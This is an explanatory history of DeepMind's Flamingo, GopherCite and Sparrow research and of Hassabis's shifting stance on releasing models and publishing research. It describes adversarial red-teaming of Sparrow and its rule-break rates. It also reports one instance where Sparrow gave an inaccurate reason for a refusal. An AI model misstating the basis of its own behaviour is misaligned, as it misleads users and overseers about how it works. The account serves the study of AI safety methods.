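A model that processes images can treat people differently because of how they look. DeepMind tested Flamingo for this by comparing its caption scores across groups of COCO photographs. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had sorted the photographs by the apparent gender and skin colour of the people in them for *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021). A score of 1 in this test equals 100 in the results above.

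| Test | Women | Men | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.899 | 0.870 | 0.955 | 0.864 |
| 32 examples | 1.172 | 1.142 | 1.128 | 1.152 |

None of the four differences was statistically significant. The lowest p-value was 0.25, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Alayrac and colleagues call the results encouraging but preliminary, and note that a larger sample might reveal a difference.

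The sample was a serious limitation. Only 7.0% of the photographs that Zhao and colleagues labelled show people with darker skin, and only 226 of 15,762 show women with darker skin. DeepMind did not examine that group separately. The largest gap in the table is about a tenth of the score, so the test could have missed a difference big enough to matter.

The caption score is also a poor measure of prejudice, because it measures similarity to captions written by people. Zhao and colleagues found racial slurs in the human captions, and differences in word choice between captions for pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. A model could copy those habits and still score equally well for both groups.

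To test for toxicity, DeepMind ran Flamingo's captions of COCO photographs through Perspective API, the program it had used on Gopher. The program flagged some captions, but the researchers read them and found none that was clearly toxic. COCO mostly shows everyday scenes, so this was an easy test. The researchers warn that sexual or violent images, or toxic text in the prompt, could produce worse results, and that anyone putting such a model into a product would need a more thorough study.

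The paper also mentions "lowering the barriers to both beneficial and malicious applications". With few-shot prompting, a developer could adapt Flamingo to help blind people with everyday photographs without collecting thousands of labelled examples, and someone else could adapt it just as easily to pick protesters out of a crowd. For details of malicious use, the model card refers readers to Weidinger and colleagues, whose list of risks does not cover models like Flamingo. DeepMind therefore had no full account of how people might misuse Flamingo, although withholding the model kept outsiders from misusing it.

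When DeepMind announced Flamingo in *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), it urged people to consider the ethical risks carefully before deploying such systems. Fourteen months later, Google DeepMind's *YouTube* (2023) reported that Flamingo was writing descriptions for new YouTube Shorts, the short videos that people watched more than 50 billion times a day. YouTube stored the descriptions as hidden data to improve its search results. This use is less risky than a public chatbot, but a wrong or biased description could still affect which videos people find. Google DeepMind gave no error rates and described no bias tests for this use.

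## Sparrow: a dialogue agent trained on rules

The Gopher paper argued that developers could deal with many harms after pre-training, when they adapt a model to a particular use. Sparrow was DeepMind's fullest attempt to do that. Glaese and colleagues took Chinchilla, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it to answer questions in conversation, show evidence for factual claims and follow 23 written rules.

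### The rules and who wrote them

The researchers wanted an agent that was helpful, correct and harmless. Those words are too vague to train on, so the researchers wrote rules short enough that a person could understand each one on its own.

| Subject | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Make no harmful generalisations about groups of people |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Make no threats |
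| Pretending to be human | 4 | Don't claim to have feelings, opinions or religious beliefs |
| Misinformation | 7 | Give no financial advice, though general questions about investment are fine |
| Helpfulness | 4 | Don't repeat yourself unnecessarily |
| General harm | 1 | Say nothing that could be considered harmful |

DeepMind's researchers chose the rules. The prompted version of Chinchilla seldom produced harmful text unless a user provoked it, so Glaese and colleagues had few failures to learn from and based most of the harm rules on published research, including the list of risks by Weidinger and colleagues. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, and the rule against conspiracy theories draws on Wikipedia's article about them. The researchers based the helpfulness rules on mistakes the prompted model often made. They left wider consultation,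 with users and the groups most exposed to harmful language, to future work.

DeepMind did not intend Sparrow's 23 rules to be a complete list. None of them specifically prohibits helping with a crime, for instance, and the closest is a general rule against harmful statements. Yet in an example from DeepMind's announcement, Sparrow refused to explain how to hotwire a car, saying it had been trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law. The refusal was sensible, but the reason Sparrow gave did not accurately describe its rules.

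### The training loop

Sparrow's training started from Chinchilla with a written prompt like the Gopher chatbot's. In the prompt's sample conversation, the assistant declines to give an opinion on American presidents and tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor. The paper calls this prompted model Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla and uses it as the baseline for later comparisons.

DeepMind then paid people, recruited through a crowdsourcing website, to judge the model's replies. It accepted only native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate education. In the preference task, a rater read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the rater moved on to the next turn. The model also wrote the user's messages, and raters chose between those too. The team collected about 50,000 comparisons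 this way and reused another 23,000 from an earlier project.

In the other task, adversarial probing, a participant saw one rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then reported whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations with successive versions of the agent.

The researchers used these judgements to train two further models, both adapted from Chinchilla. The preference model gives each reply a score, r, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices:

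P(rater picks reply b) = exp(r_b) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)

The sum runs over all the candidate replies. If there are two replies and one scores a point higher, the model predicts that raters will pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule.

DeepMind used both models to choose among candidate replies, a method called reranking. For each user message, Sparrow writes four replies without searching the web. It also writes two search queries, gets two results for each, and writes one reply based on each result. Software then scores all eight replies and shows the user the best one:

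score = [exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r̄))] × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r̄ is the average preference score, so the part in square brackets is 0.5 for a typical reply and approaches 1 for a very good one. Each p is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

The exponent 1/n turns the product into an average, which reduces the effect of any one rule, so a reply that raters would like enough can win despite probably breaking a rule. Suppose a reply is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 10% chance of following the 23rd. Its rule term is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90, which lowers its score by only a tenth. With 0.6 in the brackets, it would score 0.54, beating the 0.50 of a typical reply that follows every rule.

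Reranking is expensive, because the computer has to write eight replies to show one. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that its first attempt is better. Sparrow started this stage from a copy of Chinchilla that the team had fine-tuned on well-rated replies. It wrote a reply to a conversation, the preference and rule models scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely:

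reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

A further penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Without it, the model could end up giving only one kind of reply that happened to score well.

The conversations came from a set of questions, people's chats with earlier versions, and adversarial questions that Chinchilla generated with the method of Perez and colleagues. Sparrow also trained on conversations of up to 12 messages in which it generated both the user's and the assistant's turns. DeepMind gave the improved agent to raters, added their judgements to the data and repeated the process.

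The rule model proved necessary because an agent trained on preferences alone broke the rules more often than the baseline, though raters liked it much more. Many of the people who chose between replies had never done the probing task, so they could have picked rule-breaking replies without noticing. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training. Using both gave the lowest rate, and raters still clearly preferred that agent to the baseline.

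### Why DeepMind asked about one rule at a time

Other developers had asked raters whether a reply was harmful or safe in general, which left each rater to decide what counted as harm and to remember every type of it. Asking whether a reply breaks one specific rule is narrower and gives every rater the same standard.

Glaese and colleagues tested the difference with 1,078 conversations. In about half, participants tried to make the prompted model break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to get any kind of harmful response from it, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule.

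People told to make the model break a specific rule were more likely to get it to break that rule than people looking for harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which the second group seldom thought of even though it was on their list. Developers can therefore use narrow instructions to collect examples of the failures missing from their data.

Raters also agreed with each other more when judging specific harms (0.53) than when judging harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But agreement was low for subtle rules such as the one on microaggressions, which are small, indirect signs of prejudice.

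The narrower judgements also produced a better automatic checker. The researchers used the same measure that Rae and colleagues had used for Gopher's recognition of toxic comments, on which guessing scores 0.5. The rule model scored 0.85, and a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations scored 0.77. With half the data, the rule model scored 0.81 and the general classifier 0.69. Needing less data matters because people have to read or provoke offensive text to produce it. Some of the gain may come from a difference in design, however. The rule model answered a yes-or-no question in words, which drew on what Chinchilla had already learned about language, whereas the general classifier used a new output layer that had to learn the task from the examples.

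Specific rules cover only the problems that developers anticipated. People looked for harm in general in 566 conversations, and in 19 of them they found a type that no specific rule covered. The general rule helps find such gaps, and developers can then write new rules to cover them.

### GopherCite and the search for evidence

Raters can judge whether a reply is rude, but often can't tell whether it is true. To address this, DeepMind had the model show its evidence, an approach it first tried in March 2022 with GopherCite. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Gopher to answer a question and support its answer with a quotation from a web page.

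GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the model long extracts from the pages it finds. The model writes a short answer, gives the title of a page and quotes a passage from it. As the model writes the quotation, software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so the model can't make up a quotation, though it can still choose a misleading one.

Raters judged whether each response was plausible and supported. A response was plausible if it was a reasonable, relevant reply in a conversation, and supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's responses met both standards 80% of the time on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and 67% of the time on ELI5, a set of internet forum questions that call for longer explanations. When GopherCite declined to answer the third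 of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

An answer rated as supported can still be false. GopherCite relied on whatever pages Google returned, and when Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, they found that it could cite evidence for false claims. A rater who sees a convincing quotation from an unreliable page will mark the answer as supported.

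GopherCite answered single questions, and Sparrow extended the method to conversations. Sparrow writes its own search queries, which lets it handle follow-up questions. In one example, after questions about the International Space Station, a user asks what "they" do up there, and Sparrow interprets "they" as the astronauts. Sparrow uses an extract of up to 500 characters from one search result and displays it next to the reply. The limit is tighter than GopherCite's because the conversation and the prompt take up much of the text the model can read at once. With only one extract, Sparrow can't combine several sources, and it often copied the wording of its evidence.

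On 121 ELI5 questions, raters found Sparrow's answers plausible and supported 54% of the time and GopherCite's 59% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. In direct comparisons, they preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time. Sparrow had a quarter of GopherCite's parameters and chose from four candidate answers, while GopherCite chose from 16.

### How often Sparrow's evidence held up

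When asked a factual question, Sparrow gave a plausible answer supported by evidence 78% of the time, which is DeepMind's main figure for its accuracy. The test conversations started from 200 messages, half from ELI5 and half from people the team had asked to put factual questions to Sparrow.

The 78% covers only replies that came with evidence. Sparrow gave evidence for 84% of the questions that raters thought needed it, so it gave a plausible, supported answer to about 66% of those questions (0.84 × 0.78). The last column of the table shows this figure for each version.

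| Version | Replies with evidence that were plausible and supported | Factual questions answered with evidence | Factual questions with a plausible, supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, choosing when to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of eight replies | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned Chinchilla, best of eight replies | 76% | 91% | 69% |
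| Sparrow, best of eight replies | 78% | 84% | 66% |

Choosing among eight replies accounted for much of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added little on this measure. The paper reports a 90% confidence interval of ±2.8 percentage points for Sparrow's 78%, but with 220 replies the interval should be about ±4.6 points. Sparrow's lead over the fine-tuned version is too small to be meaningful.

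Sparrow was good at deciding when to show evidence. It agreed with raters on about 90% of 631 turns. In 7% of cases the raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of those cases they changed their minds after reading the reply.

To check accuracy more directly, some of the researchers fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search. They judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers at least mostly true and 63% completely true, compared with 44% completely true for the prompted model. These were small samples of friendly conversations, judged by people who had built the system. Glaese and colleagues warn that it is not hard to make Sparrow say something false. They published the transcripts with their ratings, so outsiders could check the judgements, although they could not question Sparrow themselves.

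### How often people could make it break a rule

When participants tried to make Sparrow break a given rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original prompted model broke rules roughly three times as often. The test used 18 of the 23 rules, excluding the four helpfulness rules and the general harm rule.

Results varied widely between rules. Training made Sparrow better at following most of them, but not the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical or legal advice. This was partly because Sparrow could search the web and often find a convincing page to support a medical answer or a stereotype.

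To protect raters, DeepMind had also collected less data on these rules. It limited how much harmful text they handled and let them skip any rule without penalty. As a result, it had 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings but only 546 for the one against stereotypes. Participants said in only 12 of 533 surveys after probing tasks that the work had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without harmful language. The limits were a reasonable precaution, but they left Sparrow with the least training data on some of the most important rules.

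In public use, Sparrow could have broken its rules more or less often than 8% of the time. Most users don't try to make a chatbot misbehave, which would lower the rate. But some attackers are more skilled and persistent than paid participants, and they share methods that work, which would raise it. The 8% also depends on the judgment of the participants, who decided whether Sparrow had broken the rule in their own conversations, and raters often disagreed about that.

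### Biases that appear only across many answers

The rule model evaluates one conversation at a time, so it can only catch harms that are visible at that scale. Sparrow could obey the rule against stereotypes, never saying that women make bad scientists, and still rarely mention women when users asked for notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues call a pattern like this, in which no single reply is at fault, a distributional harm. Sparrow's reward did not discourage such patterns.

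The researchers looked for such patterns with three tests in which each question has one answer that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it:

bias = share of answers that fit the stereotype − share that go against it

A score of 0 means an even balance, and 1 means the model always follows the stereotype. In two of the tests, Winogender and Winobias, the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In BBQ, it answers questions about people described in a few sentences. When a question is ambiguous, the sentences don't contain the answer and the model should reply that it doesn't know.

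| Test | Prompted Chinchilla | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Winobias, harder sentences | about 0.36 | about 0.36 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On Winogender, stereotyped answers rose from about 53 in every 100 to about 55, a small increase. Bias was much larger on Winobias, and training did not change it. On BBQ, bias rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger effects for age, disability and physical appearance.

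Much of the increase in bias on BBQ seems to have come from the model becoming less likely to say it didn't know. When it guessed instead, its guesses tended to match the stereotype. Raters asked to choose the best reply may well favour a definite one, in which case the training that made Sparrow more helpful would also have made it more biased. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Rules and human ratings can therefore improve every score a developer tracks while a problem that no rater can see gets worse. Finding such a problem requires testing the model on thousands of questions, as DeepMind did here. The paper's abstract reports the finding on bias, but DeepMind's announcement, which gives the 78% and 8% figures, leaves it out.

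### Why DeepMind did not deploy Sparrow

DeepMind called Sparrow a proof of concept. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped lead the work, told VentureBeat in September 2022 that DeepMind had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked whether Sparrow might suit a general assistant or a more specialised business product, Irving replied, "We're not close to there."

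The results support this. Sparrow gave medical advice when pushed, showed more bias than the model it came from on two of three tests, and sometimes made up facts. The rules and tests were only in English. But these flaws are a better argument against a public launch than against a small trial like the one Google had begun with LaMDA a month earlier.

Irving was interested in Sparrow mainly as a tool for safety research. Glaese and colleagues hoped that people would one day use conversations with AI systems to judge behaviour too complex for them to assess alone. They illustrate the difficulty with their own discussion of one short reply, in which Sparrow, asked to help find a boyfriend, said that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed that the user was a woman, but a colleague pointed out that it hadn't. Another then noticed that the reply could suggest that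 Sparrow itself had a gender.

Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health and the MIT Media Lab, told VentureBeat that Sparrow was a step in the right direction but that fixed rules would scale badly. Nobody can write a rule for everything, norms change, and a rule that is right in most cases may fail in rare and sensitive ones. Raters also bring their own biases, since people may differ in what offends them. Zuccarelli would have preferred a system that learns its rules and updates them automatically.

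Irving agreed that Sparrow would need many more rules, and expected them to become "somewhat hierarchical", with general principles at the top and details about particular cases below. Irving also said that DeepMind's researchers could not decide on the rules by themselves. Experts and outside participants would have to take part, including speakers of other languages, so that the agent would not give one answer in Spanish and another in English.

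DeepMind had partly solved the technical side of scaling to more rules. The rule model processes a conversation once and reuses most of that work for each rule, so extra rules add little computation. Glaese and colleagues still expected to need a new design for hundreds or thousands of rules. Human raters are a tighter limit, since the team never asked a rater to consider more than five rules at once.

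A drawback of Zuccarelli's alternative is that a norm a system has learned from data is much harder for people to read and object to than a written rule. But using written rules doesn't settle who gets to write them. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that the same training could enforce harmful rules just as easily, and Irving promised outside participation without giving a procedure or a date.

### The planned beta

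In January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind might release Sparrow as a private beta that year. The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* reported that Sparrow could cite sources, which ChatGPT could not. DeepMind wanted more time to work on such features. Sparrow could already show its sources in September 2022, so the remaining work was presumably to make this reliable enough for users.

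In an interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), Hassabis gave no date for a competitor to ChatGPT. He said that the company was still considering what its product had to be able to do, and that it might start with a beta version. On 2 March, Axios still expected a wider release of Sparrow that year and reported that DeepMind was working on its citations (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023).

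There is no public sign that the beta ever opened, and DeepMind does not appear to have announced its cancellation. Google's public chatbot was Bard. It first ran on a small version of LaMDA, according to TechRadar's *What is Google Bard?*, and later on PaLM 2, another Google model. In December 2023 Google put a version of Gemini, its new family of models, into Bard (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023).

The most likely explanation is that Sparrow lost its purpose as a separate product when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. Hassabis told Patel, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, that one aim of the merger was to "de-duplicate some efforts". A second chatbot built on an older model would have been an obvious candidate to cut. This is an inference from the timing, and it is not known how much of Sparrow's code, data or rules went into Google's later products.

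Irving, who had led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, later left for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, as *Why I joined AISI* explains. Sparrow's rules had a clearer influence on later work than the agent did, because Anthropic reused some of them to train its own models.

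## Hassabis's warnings and the end of the paper-only policy

On 12 January 2023 TIME published an interview in which Hassabis urged AI developers to slow down. By the end of that year DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, and Google's public chatbot was using their joint model, Gemini. The merged laboratory later became slower to publish research. It now offers the public its models but withholds more of its methods, which is nearly the reverse of DeepMind's approach to Gopher, a model it described in a paper but did not release.

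### The warnings in TIME

"I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis told TIME, reversing an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release technology first and fix its problems later. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation. He compared some of the people building it to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material". The article does not quote him naming any company.

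Billy Perrigo, who wrote the TIME article, later placed the interview in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, 2025). Most readers would have taken Hassabis's comments as a response to ChatGPT, which had been public for six weeks when the article appeared. The article also discusses ChatGPT, so Perrigo must have finished it after the launch, and some of Hassabis's answers may come from a later exchange. It is therefore unclear whether Hassabis first mentioned a private beta of Sparrow before or after ChatGPT came out. The article's comparison of Sparrow and ChatGPT is in Perrigo's words.

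Hassabis gave his warning in early November, before a competitor overtook his company, so it could not have been an excuse for falling behind, as a warning in January 2023 might have been. He may still have had OpenAI in mind, since it had already opened GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E 2 to outside users. But his concern was much older than either product. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's effects on society before anyone invented it, "not after the technology was deployed". Eustace was recalling a conversation from almost ten years earlier, but he had no obvious reason to make it up.

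Hassabis also told TIME that the company might have to change how it published research. "We have to start thinking about the freeloaders," he said, meaning people who read the field's papers without contributing any. He said these included nation states but declined to name any, adding that "it's pretty obvious, who you might think". TIME took him to be suggesting that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings openly.

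### Slower release and less publishing

Hassabis wanted developers to take longer before releasing a new system to the public, and he was considering whether they should publish less about how their systems work. He expanded on the first point in March 2023, telling Axios that developers should use the scientific method to understand a system before deciding when and how to release it.

When a careful laboratory publishes a better training method, careless ones can use it to release stronger products sooner. DeepMind's ethics committee had discussed this concern before the Chinchilla paper came out.

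They can also conflict, because scientific study depends on other people checking the results. Although outsiders could not run Chinchilla, Epoch AI's researchers found the mistake in its formula by working from a published chart. If DeepMind had withheld the paper as well as the model, nobody outside Alphabet could have caught the error or judged whether DeepMind was using the extra time to make its models safer.

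The two demands also have different reasons. Slower release is meant to protect the public from harm, while the complaint about freeloaders is about who does the work and who benefits from it. A company that reads DeepMind's papers and publishes nothing is a freeloader even if its products are harmless, and publishing everything would not stop it from being reckless. Secrecy may even encourage faster releases, because a company that keeps a discovery secret has only a temporary lead and must sell something before the lead runs out to profit from it.

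### Objections to DeepMind as an example

According to TIME, Hassabis wanted people to see DeepMind as a leader in safe and ethical research, in a field where others cared mostly about speed. The same article gives two reasons for doubt.

TIME describes Chinchilla as a "blueprint for a faster engine". Less than a year after his company had shown competitors how to get more capable models from the same computing power, Hassabis was asking them to slow down. His warning was about people who handle dangerous material without realising it, and those people could read the paper too, even if he could reply that a paper harms nobody directly and that others already knew the method.

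DeepMind had published "red lines" that ruled out using its technology for surveillance or weapons. Neither DeepMind nor its parent, Alphabet, had disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to stop Alphabet from crossing them. If it had none, DeepMind could remain cautious only as long as Alphabet agreed.

Later events strengthened this objection. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the company would never use its AI for military purposes. By April 2025 the pledge was gone, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, according to Perrigo. Asked whether he had compromised, Hassabis said he didn't think so. He said the policy had changed because the world had become more dangerous and comparable AI was now widely available from other developers. Since he defended the decision, his answer does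 not show that Google overruled him, but it does show that the pledge depended on the continued support of the company's leaders.

Some of his staff disagreed with the new course. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying and failing to stop a Google deal with the Pentagon from the inside. Turner blames powerful people and institutions for dropping their ethical promises under pressure.

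Hassabis may also have been more worried about Alphabet's control than he admitted to TIME, where he played down any suggestion that it was unsafe. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred other people, devotes a chapter of his 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*, to Hassabis's long effort to separate DeepMind from Google. Mallaby said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis "didn't like it when I wrote about that".

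A more practical problem was that hardly anyone had noticed DeepMind's example. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* points out that Sparrow came first but went "under everyone's radar", because most people care less about AI research than about whether they can use the result. DeepMind's restraint put little pressure on OpenAI, since few of OpenAI's users knew of an alternative.

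### From ChatGPT to Gemini

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, its own chatbot, and gives it to selected testers |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to people in the United States and Britain through a waiting list |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces that DeepMind and Google Brain will merge into Google DeepMind |
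| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini and puts a version of it into Bard |
| 13 December 2023 | Google gives developers access to Gemini Pro, the middle-sized version, through an API |

Hassabis told Fulterer that he had not expected ChatGPT to "go so viral". The technology surprised him less, because Google and DeepMind were working on similar systems, which they had not released for people to test. As a researcher, he was a little disappointed that the best results came from the "brute force" of more data and computing power, but he said DeepMind would build on that approach.

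In the same interview he said he still had doubts because ChatGPT sometimes made things up. This did not matter much in a chatbot for entertainment, he explained, but it would matter in one that gave medical advice. "How many mistakes do you tolerate then?" he asked. He added that nobody can fully test a system that learns, so an error rate of zero would be very hard to reach.

This remark complicates his own position. If testing can never be complete, more time in the laboratory will find more faults but will not show when a model is ready. Somebody has to choose an acceptable error rate for each use. Hassabis did not suggest one, and without one a company can call a model unready indefinitely, or call it ready when a competitor appears.

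The interview is dated 6 February 2023, the day Google announced Bard. Google's advertisement for Bard included a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Reuters noticed the mistake, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard was not DeepMind's product, so DeepMind's caution about Sparrow did not delay it.

Google had already decided to accept more risk. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to review AI products faster and "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing them. The presentation was meant for staff, so it is stronger evidence of a change in policy than anything Google's executives said in public.

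Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, then merged the two research groups. Mallaby considers this a bold decision, since the teams had competed, did not get on, and worked eight time zones apart. The main reason, according to Hassabis in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), was that training a leading model took so much computing power that even Google could not support two such projects at once.

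By then, Hassabis was talking about OpenAI in military terms. Mallaby recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that when he visited Hassabis as ChatGPT was going viral, Hassabis told him, "This is war." *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, quotes a similar remark from the book, that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn", but dates it to five months after ChatGPT's launch. These may be two conversations, or one that Mallaby dated loosely. If the later date is right, Hassabis made the remark around the time of the merger, a few months after his call for restraint appeared in TIME.

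The merger gave Hassabis a bigger job but changed who decided on release. In 2022 DeepMind's leaders could publish a paper about a model without releasing it, since no Google product depended on Gopher or Sparrow. But Google meant to put Gemini, its one leading model, into its products. Withholding it would have left those products with older technology while OpenAI improved its own. Release decisions therefore became part of running Google's business, for which Pichai was responsible. It is not publicly known how much say Hassabis had over any particular launch, or whether he ever argued for a delay and lost.

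Google also went beyond API access in February 2024 by publishing the weights of Gemma, a family of small models built with the same research as Gemini. DeepMind had not released even the smallest Gopher model.

Responsibility moved again in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had said in 2021 that making money from Gopher was not the focus, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai but is not chief executive, a title no one at Google DeepMind now holds.

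The circumstances of the leadership change show how much more damaging delays had become. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June launch target, and several leading researchers had left for competitors. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) links the change to low morale and late models, and cites current and former employees who described months of tension. In 2021, DeepMind had waited about a year after training Gopher before revealing that it existed, with no visible damage to the business.

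### How Hassabis looks back

Hassabis kept giving the warning after his job changed. In October 2023, six weeks before Google announced Gemini, he told an audience in Toronto that AI was too important for the Silicon Valley habit of "moving fast and breaking things and then fixing them afterwards", according to the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023). In February 2025, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he argued that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more developers race. He called for international rules but admitted that countries seemed to be cooperating less.

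Hassabis has also expressed some regret. Dubach, in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, quotes him as saying that, given the choice, he would have kept the technology "in the lab for longer" and worked on more projects like AlphaFold. He added that he might then have cured cancer. Dubach describes Hassabis's plan as a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. The world's best scientists would have worked carefully for ten or twenty years on each step towards general intelligence.

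This is hard to reconcile with what he told Fortune in February 2026. He said he was "very proud" of having brought back a culture of "shipping things fast" and taking calculated risks at Google. He also said that the company remained thoughtful and rigorous about what it released, and that he hoped it had the balance right. He could wish the race had never started and still be pleased to be winning it. But the interview includes no example of a launch he delayed for safety, which would be better evidence of balance than his own description.

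Mallaby argues that ChatGPT removed the choice to hold models back. Once consumers had taken to it, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), a digest of his remarks, both DeepMind and Anthropic had been reluctant to release chatbots because of toxic and invented answers, and they thought OpenAI had behaved unfairly. The biography also reports that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. If so, the rumour helped end a period in which several companies were holding back.

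That story makes a race look less inevitable than Mallaby is inclined to conclude. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that it was inevitable, partly because so much of the book concerns personal quarrels among a few founders. The reviewer also rejects competition with China as an explanation, arguing that more hostile countries have managed to agree on nuclear weapons. Still, nothing in either account suggests how DeepMind could have kept the industry slow by itself. By late 2022 several companies could build a chatbot, and a launch by any one of them was enough to end the slow pace.

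Hassabis had for years hoped to avoid this situation through what the biography calls a "singleton", a single project that would bring together the best scientists and make AI safe before anyone released it. OpenAI's founding in 2015 had already damaged that plan. Withholding models made more sense while DeepMind was clearly ahead, because a leader can wait without letting anyone else decide when the public gets the technology. Mallaby recalls that DeepMind was "not too worried" about OpenAI until ChatGPT. By the reviewer's account, though, the company had underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fallen behind for a while. It may have continued to withhold models for some time after losing the lead in language models.

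Mallaby is sure that Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely". One of his reasons is that when a publisher with no technical knowledge lectured Hassabis at a children's party on how to build AI, Hassabis politely told him it was a very good idea. That story shows good manners, but the years of effort to limit Google's control are better evidence of sincerity, because they brought Hassabis into conflict with the company that paid for his research.

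His view of regulation has become less clear. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that the world needed international standards for how companies build and deploy AI, and that developers should deal with the risks "ahead of time". In October 2026 he gave a long interview to The Wall Street Journal, which 程 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He now expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years, having long predicted five to ten. He also said it would be completely wrong to regulate something that people do not yet fully understand, because bad rules would do more harm than no rules.

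These statements could be consistent, since he might support good international standards but object to the bills legislators have written. Still, his argument against regulating now is similar to his earlier argument against releasing models, that nobody understands the systems well enough. In 2022 he took this as a reason for developers to wait. If developers no longer wait and governments should not act yet, little except the companies' own judgement remains to slow a release.

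### Fewer and slower papers

DeepMind's later conduct matched the hint about freeloaders more closely than the warning about speed. Google's paper on Gemini, published with the model in December 2023, gave parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which were designed to run on phones. It did not state how many tokens Google had trained the larger versions on, only that the team had followed the Chinchilla method in choosing the number. DeepMind had published both parameter and token counts for Gopher and Chinchilla.

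In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former researchers, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic could be embargoed for six months. Former researchers said managers were most reluctant to publish work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. The company replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and that its new rules would preserve its teams' ability to publish.

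The reply does not deny the embargo. The researchers spoke anonymously, and some had left the company, so they may have had grievances. Their accounts also cannot show how many papers the company blocked, because nobody outside can count unpublished papers. But Hassabis's own comments fit the report. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he blames "so much commercial pressure" for the decline in sharing, which he calls a shame but understandable.

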